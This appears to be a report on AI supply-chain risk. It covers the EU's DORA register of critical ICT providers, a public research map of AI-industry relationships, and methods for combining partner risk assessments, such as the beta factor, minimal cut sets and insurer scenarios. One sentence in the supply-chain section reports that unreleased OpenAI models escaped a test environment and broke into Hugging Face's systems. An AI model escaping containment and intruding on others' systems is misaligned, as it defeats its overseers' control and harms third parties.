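- the consulting and IT service companies Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT Data and Tata Consultancy Services;
- Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group's data business and Fidelity National Information Services, which supply financial data or software.

The 19,000 registers were probably more useful for identifying companies such as InterXion and Colt, which many bank customers have never heard of, than Amazon and Microsoft, whose importance to banks was already obvious. They also give the overseers a list of the firms and functions that a failure at a provider would affect.

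Google Cloud and LSEG welcomed their designation, and Microsoft and Amazon promised to cooperate, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry*. Outages have continued under oversight, including a Google Cloud fault that affected several European financial firms for hours in October 2026 and a Microsoft outage that lasted 24 hours in November. One year is too short to judge whether oversight will make such failures rarer. Even if it doesn't, DORA could be useful if banks recover faster.

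### No AI developer on the list yet

CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reported on 2 December 2026 that the list still contained no company devoted mainly to AI, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but they were designated primarily as cloud providers, because banks run so much else on their computers. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future, but he gave no date. An official at Ireland's central bank expected an AI company to be on the list "sooner rather than later".

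DORA allows any provider to apply for designation as critical, so a developer doesn't have to wait for regulators to select it using the register's data. Regulators must decide within six months. Designation could reassure banks, but it would also bring inspections.

The register may undercount AI developers. Its 19 types of service include no category for AI, so a bank that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock would probably record a cloud service from Amazon. Anthropic should appear as a subcontractor, at rank 2, if its failure would interrupt the service. But Amazon itself runs the model, so a bank could reasonably regard Anthropic as the licensor of a component instead.

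A bank that bought Fable through three clouds before the June withdrawal might therefore have listed three providers, each with two good alternatives, without naming Anthropic in any row. Supervisors could fix this by adding a column for the name and developer of any AI model that a critical service uses.

In the meantime, the authorities are approaching AI developers through their customers. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that a joint statement of 31 July 2026 set out how financial firms should manage the risks from advanced models but put no new duties on the developers. Developers that sell to banks can therefore expect more questions about their security and their own subcontractors, besides the documentation that the AI Act already requires.

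### Is it worth the trouble?

Banks' main complaint about the register is the work it takes. AFME's *DORA Register of Information* (2025), a paper from a trade association for Europe's investment and wholesale banks, lists the number of data fields, the breadth of the information and the register's several purposes among the main difficulties. Under the register's rules, a contract for three services that support four functions can need 12 rows in one table, or 24 if the provider stores the data in two countries.

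AFME represents the companies that bear the cost, but it has a point about the register's several purposes. A bank needs notice periods and recovery times to manage its own contracts, but the supervisors in the example used only a few columns to find Northcloud. A shorter annual filing, with the remaining data available on request, would keep most of the benefit and give firms more time to check the codes.

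Delay is a more serious weakness. The authorities may use data they already held at the end of the previous year, so a list published in November can rest on information nearly eleven months old. This delay would have made it hard to track Anthropic's lease in Memphis, whose price and exit dates changed within months. A bank that depended on Claude might not have reported SpaceX until the spring of 2027, when either side of the lease could already be giving notice.

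DORA partly reduces the delay. Firms must keep their own registers up to date, and a supervisor can ask for one at any time. They must also tell the supervisor in good time about any planned contract for a critical function. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, says the yearly filing does not replace this duty. However, when a supplier changes its own subcontractor, the change may not require a new contract with the bank. The bank should hear about the change from the supplier, but the central file may stay wrong until the next filing.

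The register also covers subcontractors only when they support critical functions. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Final report on draft ITS on Register of Information* (2024) justifies this limit as a matter of proportionality. It saves a great deal of work on minor contracts, but each firm decides which of its functions are critical. A translation tool that 5,000 banks treat as minor could hold confidential documents from all of them, and the company that hosts it would not have to appear in any register. For critical functions, the chain of subcontractors has no fixed limit, but a bank can record only those that its supplier discloses.

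The register does not cover some causes of shared failures. A firm records the country where a provider stores its data, but not the building. The country is enough to identify firms exposed to a national power failure, such as the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, but not to identify two services that run on the same campus in Memphis. Free software such as LiteLLM would usually be missing too, because a bank that downloads it has no contract to list.

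Anyone who stole the joined file would know which companies support many banks, which banks have no exit plan and which providers no customer has ever audited. The authorities' July statement warned that AI tools can exploit shared infrastructure and single points of failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026), and an attacker with the file would not have to search for those points. The supervisors can lower this risk by separating firms' names from their codes and letting few people query the whole file. Without the file, they could not warn the right banks when a provider fails, which seems worse.

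Supervisors may have limited power over a critical provider even after they identify it. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control the authorities will have over the large clouds when the list names only some of their EU subsidiaries. For example, it names Amazon's European company, but engineers elsewhere may run systems that company depends on. DORA requires a critical provider from outside the EU to set up a subsidiary there within 12 months. The overseer can then question that subsidiary, but it has no authority over the US government, whose order removed Fable.

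### What AI developers would have to file

AI developers could file a similar register. It could keep the identifiers, the ranks and the yearly joining of the filings, but the columns would have to change because a developer's partners do more than supply technology.

| Partner or component | What DORA's register records | What a developer's register would need |
|---|---|---|
| Data vendors | Subscriptions to data services | Custom training data, ratings and test questions, and what stays on the vendor's systems |
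| Human contractors | The company that supplies IT services | The staffing company, the number of accounts and the unreleased models they can reach |
| Free software | Usually nothing, as there is no contract | Components that handle passwords, keys or unreleased models |
| Compute providers | The country | A code for each site and its share of the developer's capacity |
| Deployment partners | Nothing, as the firm lists suppliers and not sales channels | Who holds a copy of the model, who can see the prompts and who can switch it off |
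| Investors and lenders | The provider's parent company | Any other role that a partner has, such as shareholder, reseller or competitor |

Personal data would need a different approach. DORA's register can identify a self-employed provider by passport number, which is tolerable for a bank with a few freelance programmers. A developer with thousands of outside workers should report the company that supplies them and how many accounts they have, without identifying individual workers.

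The thresholds would not transfer either. If five developers filed, each would make up 20% of the total, so a supplier with just one of them as a customer would meet a 10% threshold. A better rule would flag any company that appears in two or more developers' registers, at any rank. Mercor would have met it easily. When Mercor's breach became known, a regulator with this file could have told each affected developer which of its other vendors had staff with access to unreleased models. That would not have prevented the theft, and a yearly file could not have recorded which version of LiteLLM Mercor was running.

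Secrecy is harder to protect in a small group. A bank is hard to identify among thousands of others, but if a regulator announced that three of five AI developers shared a vendor, the industry would soon work out which three. The regulator would therefore have to send its warnings privately and publish little. Developers would also have good reason to object to a file that listed every route to their unreleased models. They could report only counts in the sensitive columns and keep the details on their own premises for inspection.

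European officials have so far discussed AI developers as suppliers for financial supervisors to oversee, rather than as companies that should file their own registers. Designating Anthropic or OpenAI under DORA would still help, because the Lead Overseer could ask where a model runs and which subcontractors support it, and compare the answers with those of Amazon and Google. But its authority would come from banks' use of the model, so it would have little reason to ask who wrote the training data or which contractor can log in to a model that no bank has bought.

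## A public map of the AI supply chain

European supervisors can see which suppliers banks share because the law requires every bank to file a list of its contracts. AI developers have no such duty, so anyone who wants a similar overview must build it from what companies and journalists publish. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford did this in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), using more than 13,000 documents dated November 2022 to October 2026. Anyone can search their map online.

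Stanford CRFM's *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023) mapped the links between datasets, models and products, partly to find out which products would suffer if OpenAI's API went down. *AI Supply Chains*, by Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, was a later, first formal study of the subject and used two case studies. In the May 2025 talk *AI Supply Chains*, Cen gave four reasons for mapping organisations: single failures that spread, market power, blurred responsibility, and movements of staff that reveal shortages and conflicts of interest.

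### Organisations and arrows

The map is a graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of organisations, called nodes, and E is the set of links between them. A link (u, v) is an arrow from a provider u to a user v. If Nvidia sells chips to Amazon, the arrow runs from Nvidia to Amazon. Arrows in a dependency graph run the other way, from user to provider. A partnership has no clear direction, so it counts as two arrows, one each way.

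An organisation's *descendants* are all the organisations reachable from it by following the arrows forward. If a chipmaker supplies a cloud company, which supplies a developer, which supplies a hospital, the last three are all descendants of the chipmaker. A *cycle* is a path that leads back to its start. For example, if A invests in B, B in C, and C in A, none of them is clearly upstream of the others.

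The "one-sided dependency" link breaks the rule about direction. The map uses it when an organisation simply builds on another's product, and the arrow runs from user to provider. The South Korean company SK Group has such an arrow to Nvidia because its chip business models its factories with Nvidia's software. Someone who followed every type of arrow would therefore list Nvidia as SK's descendant, even though Nvidia is the supplier here. Counting only supply links avoids this mistake.

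### From search results to links

The search starts from 36 companies and institutes that develop large models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and DeepSeek. A program runs eight Google searches per developer for each month since November 2022. It uses one set of keywords about partnerships and agreements and another about investments and acquisitions, and runs each set separately on the whole web, TechCrunch, VentureBeat and Yahoo Finance. This yields at most 60 results per developer per month. The program then downloads the pages, except those behind paywalls or other barriers.

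An OpenAI language model reads each document twice and extracts every relationship between two named parties, with a one-sentence description and the supporting passage. The model then labels each relationship's type, direction, status and subject. Each entry includes the address of its source so that readers can check it, which is why Cen and colleagues chose public pages over commercial databases.

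For their analysis they removed individual people, rivalries, public comments, relationships that had ended and entries with unclear labels. This left 100,079 entries containing 15,406 different names. They merged variant names, for example counting DeepMind and Alphabet as Google, and dropped every organisation that appeared fewer than three times, which left 4,520 organisations. They then combined entries with the same pair of organisations, direction, type and month into 37,472 links. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI therefore counts once for every month in which a document mentions it, so the number of links reflects publicity as well as business.

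An accuracy check compared 50 randomly chosen entries with their sources. Forty-five were right on all five points: the article's title, the two names, the type of relationship and its status. Four others could not be checked because the page was gone, had changed or, in one case, was in Russian. The remaining entry listed an investment as "proposed" when the article described a completed deal.

One error in 46 is a good result, but with a sample this small, the true error rate could be as high as about 11%. The check did not cover whether the arrows point the right way, and it could not measure how many relationships the search missed. Missing relationships matter more than false ones to someone assessing risk, because a reader can catch a false entry by opening its source but can't find a missing one that way.

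### The most central organisations

There are several ways to measure how central an organisation is, and they produce different leaders.

| Measure | What it counts | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | The links attached to an organisation | Google 1,345; Nvidia 1,163; Microsoft 1,031 |
| Betweenness | How often an organisation lies on the shortest path between two others | Google 0.163; Nvidia 0.120; Microsoft 0.115 |
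| PageRank | Links, with more weight for those from well-linked organisations | OpenAI 0.051; Nvidia 0.044; Google 0.044 |
| Descendants | Organisations within two steps downstream | Nvidia 1,817; Google 1,773; Microsoft 1,737 |
| SpringRank | How far upstream an organisation stands, in supply links only | TSMC 1.60; Groq 1.41; Crusoe 1.25 |

PageRank normally rises with the number of arrows an organisation receives, so OpenAI's first place may mainly reflect the many important companies that fund and supply it. When only supply links count, Nvidia loses its lead in descendants, with 1,017 to Google's 1,019 and Amazon's 1,018.

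The 15 organisations with the most links are all on the starting list of 36. They may well be the most important, but the program also searched by name every month only for organisations on that list. SpringRank is more informative because it takes into account the direction of supply. It places the chip manufacturer TSMC and the computing companies Groq and Crusoe, none of which was on the list, towards the supplier end, and buyers such as US federal agencies, the US military and Uber at the other.

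### How concentrated the links are

Cen and colleagues measure concentration among companies in three ways. The Gini coefficient is 0 when every company has the same number of links and approaches 1 when a single company has them all. They also use the share of links held by the top 10% of companies, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of the companies' shares. Four companies with a quarter each have an HHI of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of companies with equal shares that would have the same HHI, here four.

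| Part of the map | Companies | Gini | Share of the top 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 38.2 |

Computing is the most concentrated part of the supply chain, which fits what is known about Nvidia and TSMC. But the figures count links rather than money, so IBM's supply of models to three.ws, a platform for 3D AI agents, counts the same as Corning's multibillion-dollar agreement to supply Amazon with optical fibre. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration.

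The paper's conclusion that concentration is rising has weaker support. The Gini coefficient and the top 10% share have trended upward since the end of 2023, but so has the equivalent number of equal companies, which by the paper's own definition means less concentration. These trends can occur together when many small companies join a market. Suppose a market starts with four companies that have 25% each, and later has six with 15% each and 20 with 0.5% each. The Gini coefficient rises from 0 to about 0.67, but the equivalent number of equal companies also rises, from 4 to 7.4, and customers have six large suppliers to choose from instead of four.

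### Groups, bridges and chokepoints

The Louvain method sorts the organisations into groups with many links inside them and few between them. The grouping's modularity score is near 0 when the groups are no more separate than chance would produce, and near 1 when almost no links run between them. The map's score is 0.416, and 55.4% of its links run between groups.

One group has 463 members, including OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank. Another has 430, including Anthropic, Amazon, Palantir and US federal agencies. Members of the same group are not necessarily on friendly terms. For example, the United States is in the same group as Huawei and DeepSeek, and the most persistent type of link between the United States and China is regulation.

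To find chokepoints, Cen and colleagues count each organisation's neighbours in other groups. Google has 574, OpenAI 496, Microsoft 459 and Nvidia 443. In computing, Nvidia has 165, more than three times as many as second-placed AMD. They conclude that the network is sensitive to the failure of these bridging companies.

A bridge is a chokepoint only if its neighbours have no other route, which a count of neighbours does not show. TSMC has 27 such neighbours in computing and ranks eighth. Yet Nvidia relies on TSMC to make its chips, so a long stoppage at TSMC would soon affect Nvidia's 165 neighbours. A better test would remove one organisation at a time and count how many others lose their last source of chips. Engineers do something similar when they look for cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that stop a system.

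In the data part of the map, the ten organisations with the most bridges are all on the starting list. None of them is a specialist data vendor, so the ranking would not help an assessor find another vendor like Mercor.

### Money that travels in a loop

The map clearly shows how long relationships last. At least one document links Microsoft and OpenAI in each of the 48 months, and Anthropic and Google in 44 of them. Readers can also use the map's descriptions to trace circular deals. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. G42 is a founding partner of the investment firm MGX, which invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI has committed to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft. The researcher David Widder considers the AI supply chain full of mixed incentives and is not optimistic that the companies in charge will police themselves, according to Marketplace's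 *Circular spaghetti* (2026).

A program that looked for cycles in the graph could miss this loop. Supply arrows follow the service, not the payment, so OpenAI's purchase appears as an arrow from Microsoft to OpenAI, and the arrows for all four deals lead towards OpenAI. Similarly, Amazon invests in Anthropic and rents computers to it, and both arrows point to Anthropic. Anyone studying circular finance would have to reverse the supply arrows first. Cen and colleagues found their examples by searching the descriptions and do not report how many cycles the map contains.

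### Scale AI and its rival customers

Scale AI is a data vendor that competes with Mercor. The map has arrows from Scale to Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta when it is limited to established relationships about data. Each arrow opens a sentence such as "Scale AI helps Google prepare data used to train cutting-edge AI models", with a link to the article. According to other entries, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale in June 2025.

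Together, these entries show that Meta had bought nearly half of a company handling its rivals' training data. Each fact was already public, but a developer's own file on Scale might have listed only its own contract. Some customers reportedly left Scale that month. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests they may have helped Mercor grow from $100 million in annualised revenue in March 2025 to more than $450 million by September. If so, developers left one shared vendor because of a conflict of interest and moved to another, which suffered a breach six months later.

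The Scale branch also has two weaknesses that affect the rest of the map, where links can remain after the relationships they describe have ended. Each entry records a relationship's status on the day of the article, and when a later article reports that a contract has ended, the filter removes the later entry and keeps the earlier one. The paper's diagram of OpenAI's customers still says that Microsoft has "exclusive access" to OpenAI's technology, from an article about 2022, next to an arrow for OpenAI's sales through Google Cloud.

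The other weakness is that two consecutive arrows may be unrelated. The news site TechCrunch is one of Scale's descendants through Meta, because Meta once answered the site's questions about how Meta uses people's photographs. The World Bank is another, through Microsoft, which gives it data on AI adoption. A problem with Scale's data would not reach either of them through these links. A large number of descendants is therefore a reason to read the links, but it is a poor measure of how far a failure would spread.

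### What a reader could have found before the 2026 incidents

Readers can use the map's date filter to consider what they could have learned from documents published before each incident. The answers below are inferences from the map's rules and from what was public at the time.

| Dependency | In the map beforehand? | What would still have been missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developers shared Mercor | Probably, at least in part | What Mercor stored for each of them |
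| Mercor used LiteLLM, and LiteLLM used Trivy | Almost certainly not | Everything |
| An Anthropic contractor's employee could help outsiders reach Mythos | No | Everything |
| Claude and Grok both relied on SpaceX's computers | Yes, from May 2026 | The sites, and each model's share of its capacity there |
| Three clouds sold one developer's model | Yes | How quickly a government order could stop all three |
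| The military used Claude through Palantir | Probably | The limits in the contract, and who could check them |

LiteLLM is not on the map because the instructions to the language model exclude products and technologies as actors. Its maker could be included, but companies rarely announce that they have installed a free program, and the filter removes organisations that appear fewer than three times. This excludes misspellings and trivia, but also small suppliers on which many companies may rely.

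A public map would have worked well for the Colossus lease, since Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) had reported the deal almost four months before the outage. But the node for SpaceX covers all the company's buildings. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), a page in a directory of data centres, filled part of this gap by June. It named SpaceXAI as the chips' owner and Anthropic as their user, and estimated the site's computing power at 340 megawatts.

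*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 positions and records headquarters and production separately. Swiss companies are linked to nine of the positions, but activity in Switzerland accounts for only one. A map of organisations could likewise list each company's sites.

The map may also contain a useful warning that few people notice. In August 2026, a single document reported that xAI had agreed with Mississippi's environmental regulator to remove its temporary turbines by July 2027, which matters to anyone who depends on the company's power supply. By contrast, 35 documents covered the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership in April. About 80% of the monthly links have only one supporting document, so a reader who kept only those with two or more, as Cen and colleagues do for one of their diagrams, would lose the turbine agreement and most of the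 map.

Some incidents do not follow supply links. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A complete list of Hugging Face's suppliers would not have revealed the danger, because it came from an experiment at another company.

### How much depends on a link

A link on the map, even if correct and current, doesn't show how much depends on it. According to Weinberg and Hornstein's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, financial documents seen by The Information show that AI developers provided about 91% of Mercor's $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026. This explains why losing OpenAI or Google would hurt Mercor. To judge its reliance on Mercor, a developer would need to know the share of its own training data that comes from Mercor, which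 is probably known only inside the developer.

When public sources give amounts, the amounts can conflict. In February 2026 one article in the collection described a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and another reported that Nvidia was close to investing about $20 billion. Company filings are more reliable, but the SEC's website is not among the 25 most common sources. Anthropic's prospectus would supply some exact shares, such as the combined share of its sales that comes through Amazon and Google. The map could store such figures with their dates and mark all other links "share unknown".

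Adding names to the starting list would take little work. Each new organisation needs eight searches for each of the 48 months, or 384 in all, so ten data vendors would need 3,840. This would probably reveal more of the vendors' other customers, though not the free software they run or the terms of their contracts.

A developer can already use the map to prepare for a supplier review. Before renewing a data vendor's contract, it can look up the vendor's investors and which rivals the vendor serves, then check the sources to see whether those links are current. It can then ask how the vendor keeps those customers' work separate. The vendor may refuse to discuss its clients, but it will find it harder to give a general answer to a developer that already has a list of them.

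## Combining separate assessments into one profile

A developer that learns which suppliers its partners share, whether from a public map or from the partners themselves, still has to work out how much the sharing matters. A hypothetical developer has a data vendor, a contractor that tests its security, a compute provider and a deployment partner. Its staff assess each partner separately and estimate that each has a 5% chance of a serious incident per year.

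### Four partners rated at 5%

Suppose each of the four partners independently has a 5% chance of an incident in a given year. The chance that none has one is 0.95⁴ = 81.5%, so the chance of at least one incident is 18.5%. The chance that all four have one in the same year is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000, the same as for Anthropic's four possible problems with Amazon. On average, 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 partners have an incident each year.

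Now suppose that all four use the same free program to connect to AI models, as many companies did with LiteLLM. In 2% of years attackers compromise the program and all four partners suffer. The other 3 points of each partner's 5% come from its own weaknesses. Those 3 points fall in the 98% of years when the program is safe, so within those years a partner's chance of an incident is 0.03 ÷ 0.98 = 3.06%. The totals become:

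- at least one incident: 0.02 + 0.98 × (1 − 0.9694⁴) = 13.5%;
- incidents at all four: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306⁴ = 2.0%, or about 1 in 50;
- average number of partners with an incident: 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 4 × 0.0306 = 0.2.

Every rating is still 5% and the average is still 0.2, but a year in which everything goes wrong is now about 3,200 times as likely.

| Partners with an incident in a year | Nothing shared | One shared program |
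|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 86.5% |
| One | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Two | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Three | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| All four | 0.0006% | 2.0% |

Years without incidents also become more common, because the incidents bunch together. A developer that judged its partners by their record would probably think the second group safer. Even ten years of records would not help much, since the program would have an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of getting through them unharmed.

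### The beta factor

Engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. A nuclear plant may have several emergency generators, and a maintenance mistake repeated on each can disable them all. The *beta factor* (β) is the share of a component's failures that comes from causes affecting the whole group. In the example, 2 of each partner's 5 points come from the shared program, so β = 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4.

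A handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, gives the formula Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ, where Q is the total chance that one component fails. In this example, 5% = 3% + 2%. The chance that the whole group fails is roughly βQ, however large the group is. If the developer added six more partners that used the same program, all ten would still fail together about once in 50 years.

The formula allows only for failures of one component or of the entire group. If only the data vendor and the contractor used the program, all four partners would fail together about once in 19,000 years, but those two would still fail together about once in 48 years. The NRC uses a more detailed method, the *alpha factor* model, which works from records of how many past events disabled exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. The NRC considers the beta factor useful when information about common causes is limited,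 so it suits AI developers, who have no such records to share.

The handbook groups components based on shared operating conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. An assessor of AI partners could similarly look for shared working practices, buildings, software and support staff. Buying from different companies is not enough to prevent shared failures. In 1998, packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant. The plant had two kinds of pump so that one fault would not disable both, but both kinds used similar packing.

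### One developer, six answers

To compare methods, the developer needs estimates of what each incident would cost it. Suppose an incident involving the data vendor would cost $40 million, the contractor $20 million, the compute provider $100 million and the deployment partner $40 million. Customers can reach the model through the compute provider's machines or through the deployment partner, which runs its own copy.

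| Method | Nothing shared | One shared program |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour in the register | Amber | Amber |
| Worst colour in the register | Red | Red |
| Summed expected loss | $10 million a year | $10 million a year |
| One-in-100-year loss | $100 million | $200 million |
| Smallest failures that cut off all customers | Compute provider and deployment partner together | The program alone, or both partners together |
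| Loss if attackers compromise the program | None | $200 million |

The first three results are the same in both columns, so a developer using only those methods could not tell the two situations apart.

### Rolling up colour-coded registers

Many companies multiply likelihood by impact in each row of a risk register and colour-code the result. For the four partners, this gives expected losses of $2 million, $1 million, $5 million and $2 million a year. If green means less than $1.5 million and red more than $3.5 million, the contractor is green, the compute provider is red and the other two are amber.

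A developer might rate its compute provider red, two other partners amber and a fourth green. If green counts as 1, amber as 2 and red as 3, the average is 2, or amber, which hides the compute provider's red rating. Adding four green suppliers would lower the average to 1.5 even though nothing had become safer. Reporting the worst colour instead would show the red rating, but it wouldn't change if a second partner turned red, and in a company with hundreds of suppliers it would probably always be red.

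NIST's guidance on consolidating registers is more careful. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025), in *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for Enterprise Risk Management and Governance Oversight*, divide the work into three steps:

- **Aggregation** puts all the registers in one place and gives each row an identifier, such as A-1 for the first risk from system A, so that a reader can trace it back.
- **Normalisation** gives the rows the same columns and scales. One register's "high, medium, low" might become another's "1, 2, 3".
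- **Analysis** merges duplicates, resolves differences between owners and picks out the risks that senior managers should see.

Quinn and colleagues suggest, as one option, merging the likelihoods and impacts into three-point estimates, with the lowest value as the best case, the highest as the worst and the mean of the others as the most likely. For the invented developer, this gives a likelihood of 5% on all three points and an impact of $20 million at best, $40 million most likely and $100 million at worst. In a bad year, the developer could lose twice that worst case. The method is meant for similar risks recorded by different parts of an organisation, so it is a poor choice for four partners that can fail together.

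Merging duplicates could expose the shared program only if somebody looks at causes. In an example from Quinn and colleagues, three registers describe the theft of business documents, health records and financial information, and a manager merges them into one risk of theft by malicious code. Those three thefts might have unrelated causes. In the developer's registers, the vendor's row might read "theft of training data" and the compute provider's row "service interruption". Nobody would merge these rows, although the same program could cause both problems. A column for the underlying cause would let staff sort the rows by cause.

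According to the guidance, managers should still read the original registers when they have a summary, and formulas do not replace judgement. Reading the originals matters here because the program's name is more likely to appear in a partner's detailed answers than in a coloured summary.

### Adding up expected losses

To find the expected loss, multiply each partner's chance of an incident by the incident's cost, then add the results. For the four partners, this is 0.05 × ($40 million + $20 million + $100 million + $40 million) = $10 million a year. As in the Amazon example, a shared cause does not change this average, so the average is useful for setting a yearly budget but not for deciding how much to hold in reserve.

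Quinn and colleagues mention reporting the *probable maximum loss* or the *value at risk*, a loss that the company should exceed only in a stated small share of years. If nothing is shared, the developer loses more than $100 million in only 0.7% of years, so its one-in-100-year loss is $100 million. With the shared program, it loses the full $200 million in 2% of years, so its one-in-100-year loss doubles to $200 million.

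Expected loss is more useful when the program has its own row and each partner's row includes only the 3% that comes from that partner's weaknesses.

| Source of the loss | Chance a year | Cost | Expected loss | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared program | 2% | $200 million | $4.0 million | Red |
| Compute provider's own weaknesses | 3% | $100 million | $3.0 million | Amber |
| Data vendor's own weaknesses | 3% | $40 million | $1.2 million | Green |
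| Deployment partner's own weaknesses | 3% | $40 million | $1.2 million | Green |
| Contractor's own weaknesses | 3% | $20 million | $0.6 million | Green |

The total is still $10 million, but the only red row is now for a free program that was missing from the original register. On these estimates, removing the program or making it harmless would be worth up to $4 million a year.

### Dependency graphs and minimal cut sets

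The developer can find out which failures matter most by marking on its dependency graph where a component needs everything below it (AND) and where one working branch is enough (OR). *Icebergs in the Clouds* (Ford, 2012) proposed this for cloud services. In its example, an application stores its data with two separate companies, and either one is enough to keep it working. But both companies buy their network connection from the same third company, so a failure there cuts off all the data.

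A *cut set* is a group of failures that together cause the harm in question. It is *minimal* if removing any one of them would prevent the harm. For the invented developer, the harm is that no customer can reach the model:

1. Customers have two routes, so both must fail.
2. The compute provider's route fails if its own systems fail or attackers compromise the program.
3. The deployment partner's route fails if its own systems fail or attackers compromise the program.
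4. The minimal cut sets are therefore {program} and {compute provider's own failure, deployment partner's own failure}.

The chance that at least one cut set occurs in a year is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² = 2.1%, or 1 in 48. If nothing were shared, it would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400. *A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability Auditing to the Clouds* (Zhai, 2015) ranks each cut set by its probability divided by the probability of the whole outage. By that measure, the shared program accounts for about 96% of the risk.

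Even this understates the difference, because it counts any two incidents in the same year as overlapping. If each outage lasts a week, two unrelated outages in the same year overlap only about 4% of the time, so outages at independent partners would cut off all customers about once in 10,000 years. A failure of the program would disable both routes at once.

Analysts can also rank cut sets by size, which needs no probabilities. Any set with one member is a failure that can cause the harm alone. Zhai found such a set in a small test cloud, where the software that assigns work to machines had put both copies of a storage service on the same server. In a model of a real data centre, only 27 of the 190 ways to place two copies (14%) avoided such hidden sharing.

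Finding every minimal cut set gets very slow as graphs grow. For large graphs, Zhai's program randomly marks each component as working or failed, records which combinations bring the service down, and repeats this many times. It can miss some sets. A developer with a few dozen important suppliers could probably calculate every set exactly.

The method leaves out anything that can't be classed as either working or failed. For example, a vendor whose data gets slightly worse every month never counts as failed in the graph. Each graph also covers only one harm, so the developer needs another graph for a different harm, such as a stranger gaining access to an unreleased model.

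### Scenarios borrowed from insurers

Insurers worry about accumulation, in which one event produces claims from many customers at once. They often respond by choosing an event and asking who would suffer losses. Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios* requires every syndicate (a group that writes insurance in the Lloyd's market) to estimate its losses from the same list of events, which includes a Florida windstorm, a Japanese earthquake and cyber risks. Lloyd's monitors the total across all syndicates.

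Insurers are extending the idea to shared technology. A report by the Geneva Association (2023), an insurance industry research body, describes several ways cyber losses accumulate, including supply chain disruption and flaws in open-source software. In *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, Lopez and Nkameni (2026) propose a way to model cloud outages and measure how well an insurer has spread its customers. They note that the EU's insurance supervisor has identified a cloud outage as a key scenario for stress tests.

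The invented developer could put three scenarios to its partners and its own finance staff, and might get the following estimates.

| Scenario | Data vendor | Contractor | Compute provider | Deployment partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers compromise the shared program | $40 million | $20 million | $100 million | $40 million | $200 million |
| The compute provider's largest site loses power for three days | 0 | 0 | $100 million | $15 million | $115 million |
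| A government orders the newest model off the market | 0 | 0 | $60 million | $45 million | $105 million |

In the power scenario, the deployment partner turns out to keep some of its machines at the same site. In the government scenario, the compute provider does nothing wrong, but the developer still has to pay for computers it can't use. Neither loss would appear in an ordinary assessment of how likely each partner is to fail.

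The developer could also limit the loss from any single cause to, for example, $150 million. To meet that limit, it could persuade the compute provider to replace the program. The loss from a compromise would fall to $100 million, and the program alone could no longer cut off all customers.

Partners can answer a scenario more easily because it needs no estimate of likelihood. Without that estimate, however, it does not show whether to spend money on the power supply or on the program first. It also covers only events that somebody has thought of.

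Insurers disagree about whether AI needs new scenarios. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports that Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, thinks a flaw in one widely used model could cause losses in many industries and countries at once. *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, from the actuarial society CAS, reports that analysts at Guy Carpenter, another broker, argued that AI alone does not create the kind of single point of failure that usually concerns catastrophe modellers, though it will probably make cyber incidents more frequent and severe. The withdrawal of Fable in June partly supports Gallagher Re, because one order cut off customers of all three clouds, but it caused too little disruption to show how much losing an established model would cost.

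### When risks interact

The methods described so far assume that the losses from two incidents equal the sum of what each would cause alone. This assumption fails if supplier risks interact. Sheh and Geappen argue that they can in AI, whereas in other systems they may simply add up.

One example is a hospital chatbot that normally uses a specialised medical model but silently switches to a general one when the medical model is unavailable. Suppose doctors ask it 200,000 questions a year, the medical model gets 1 answer in 1,000 wrong, the general model gets 1 in 20 wrong, and the medical model is unavailable 2% of the time. The medical model then answers 196,000 questions and gets 196 wrong, while the general model answers 4,000 and gets 200 wrong. The general model handles 2% of the questions but produces about half of the errors, and the doctors do not know which questions it answered.

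An assessor reading the medical supplier's file would find a short outage, which sounds harmless because doctors can look things up. In the general supplier's file, an error rate of 1 in 20 on medical questions might not matter, since the model isn't meant for them. The 200 wrong answers come from the rule connecting the two models, and the company that set up the chatbot wrote that rule. Sheh and Geappen suggest that the hospital forbid the silent switch and require a clear notice whenever the medical model is unavailable.

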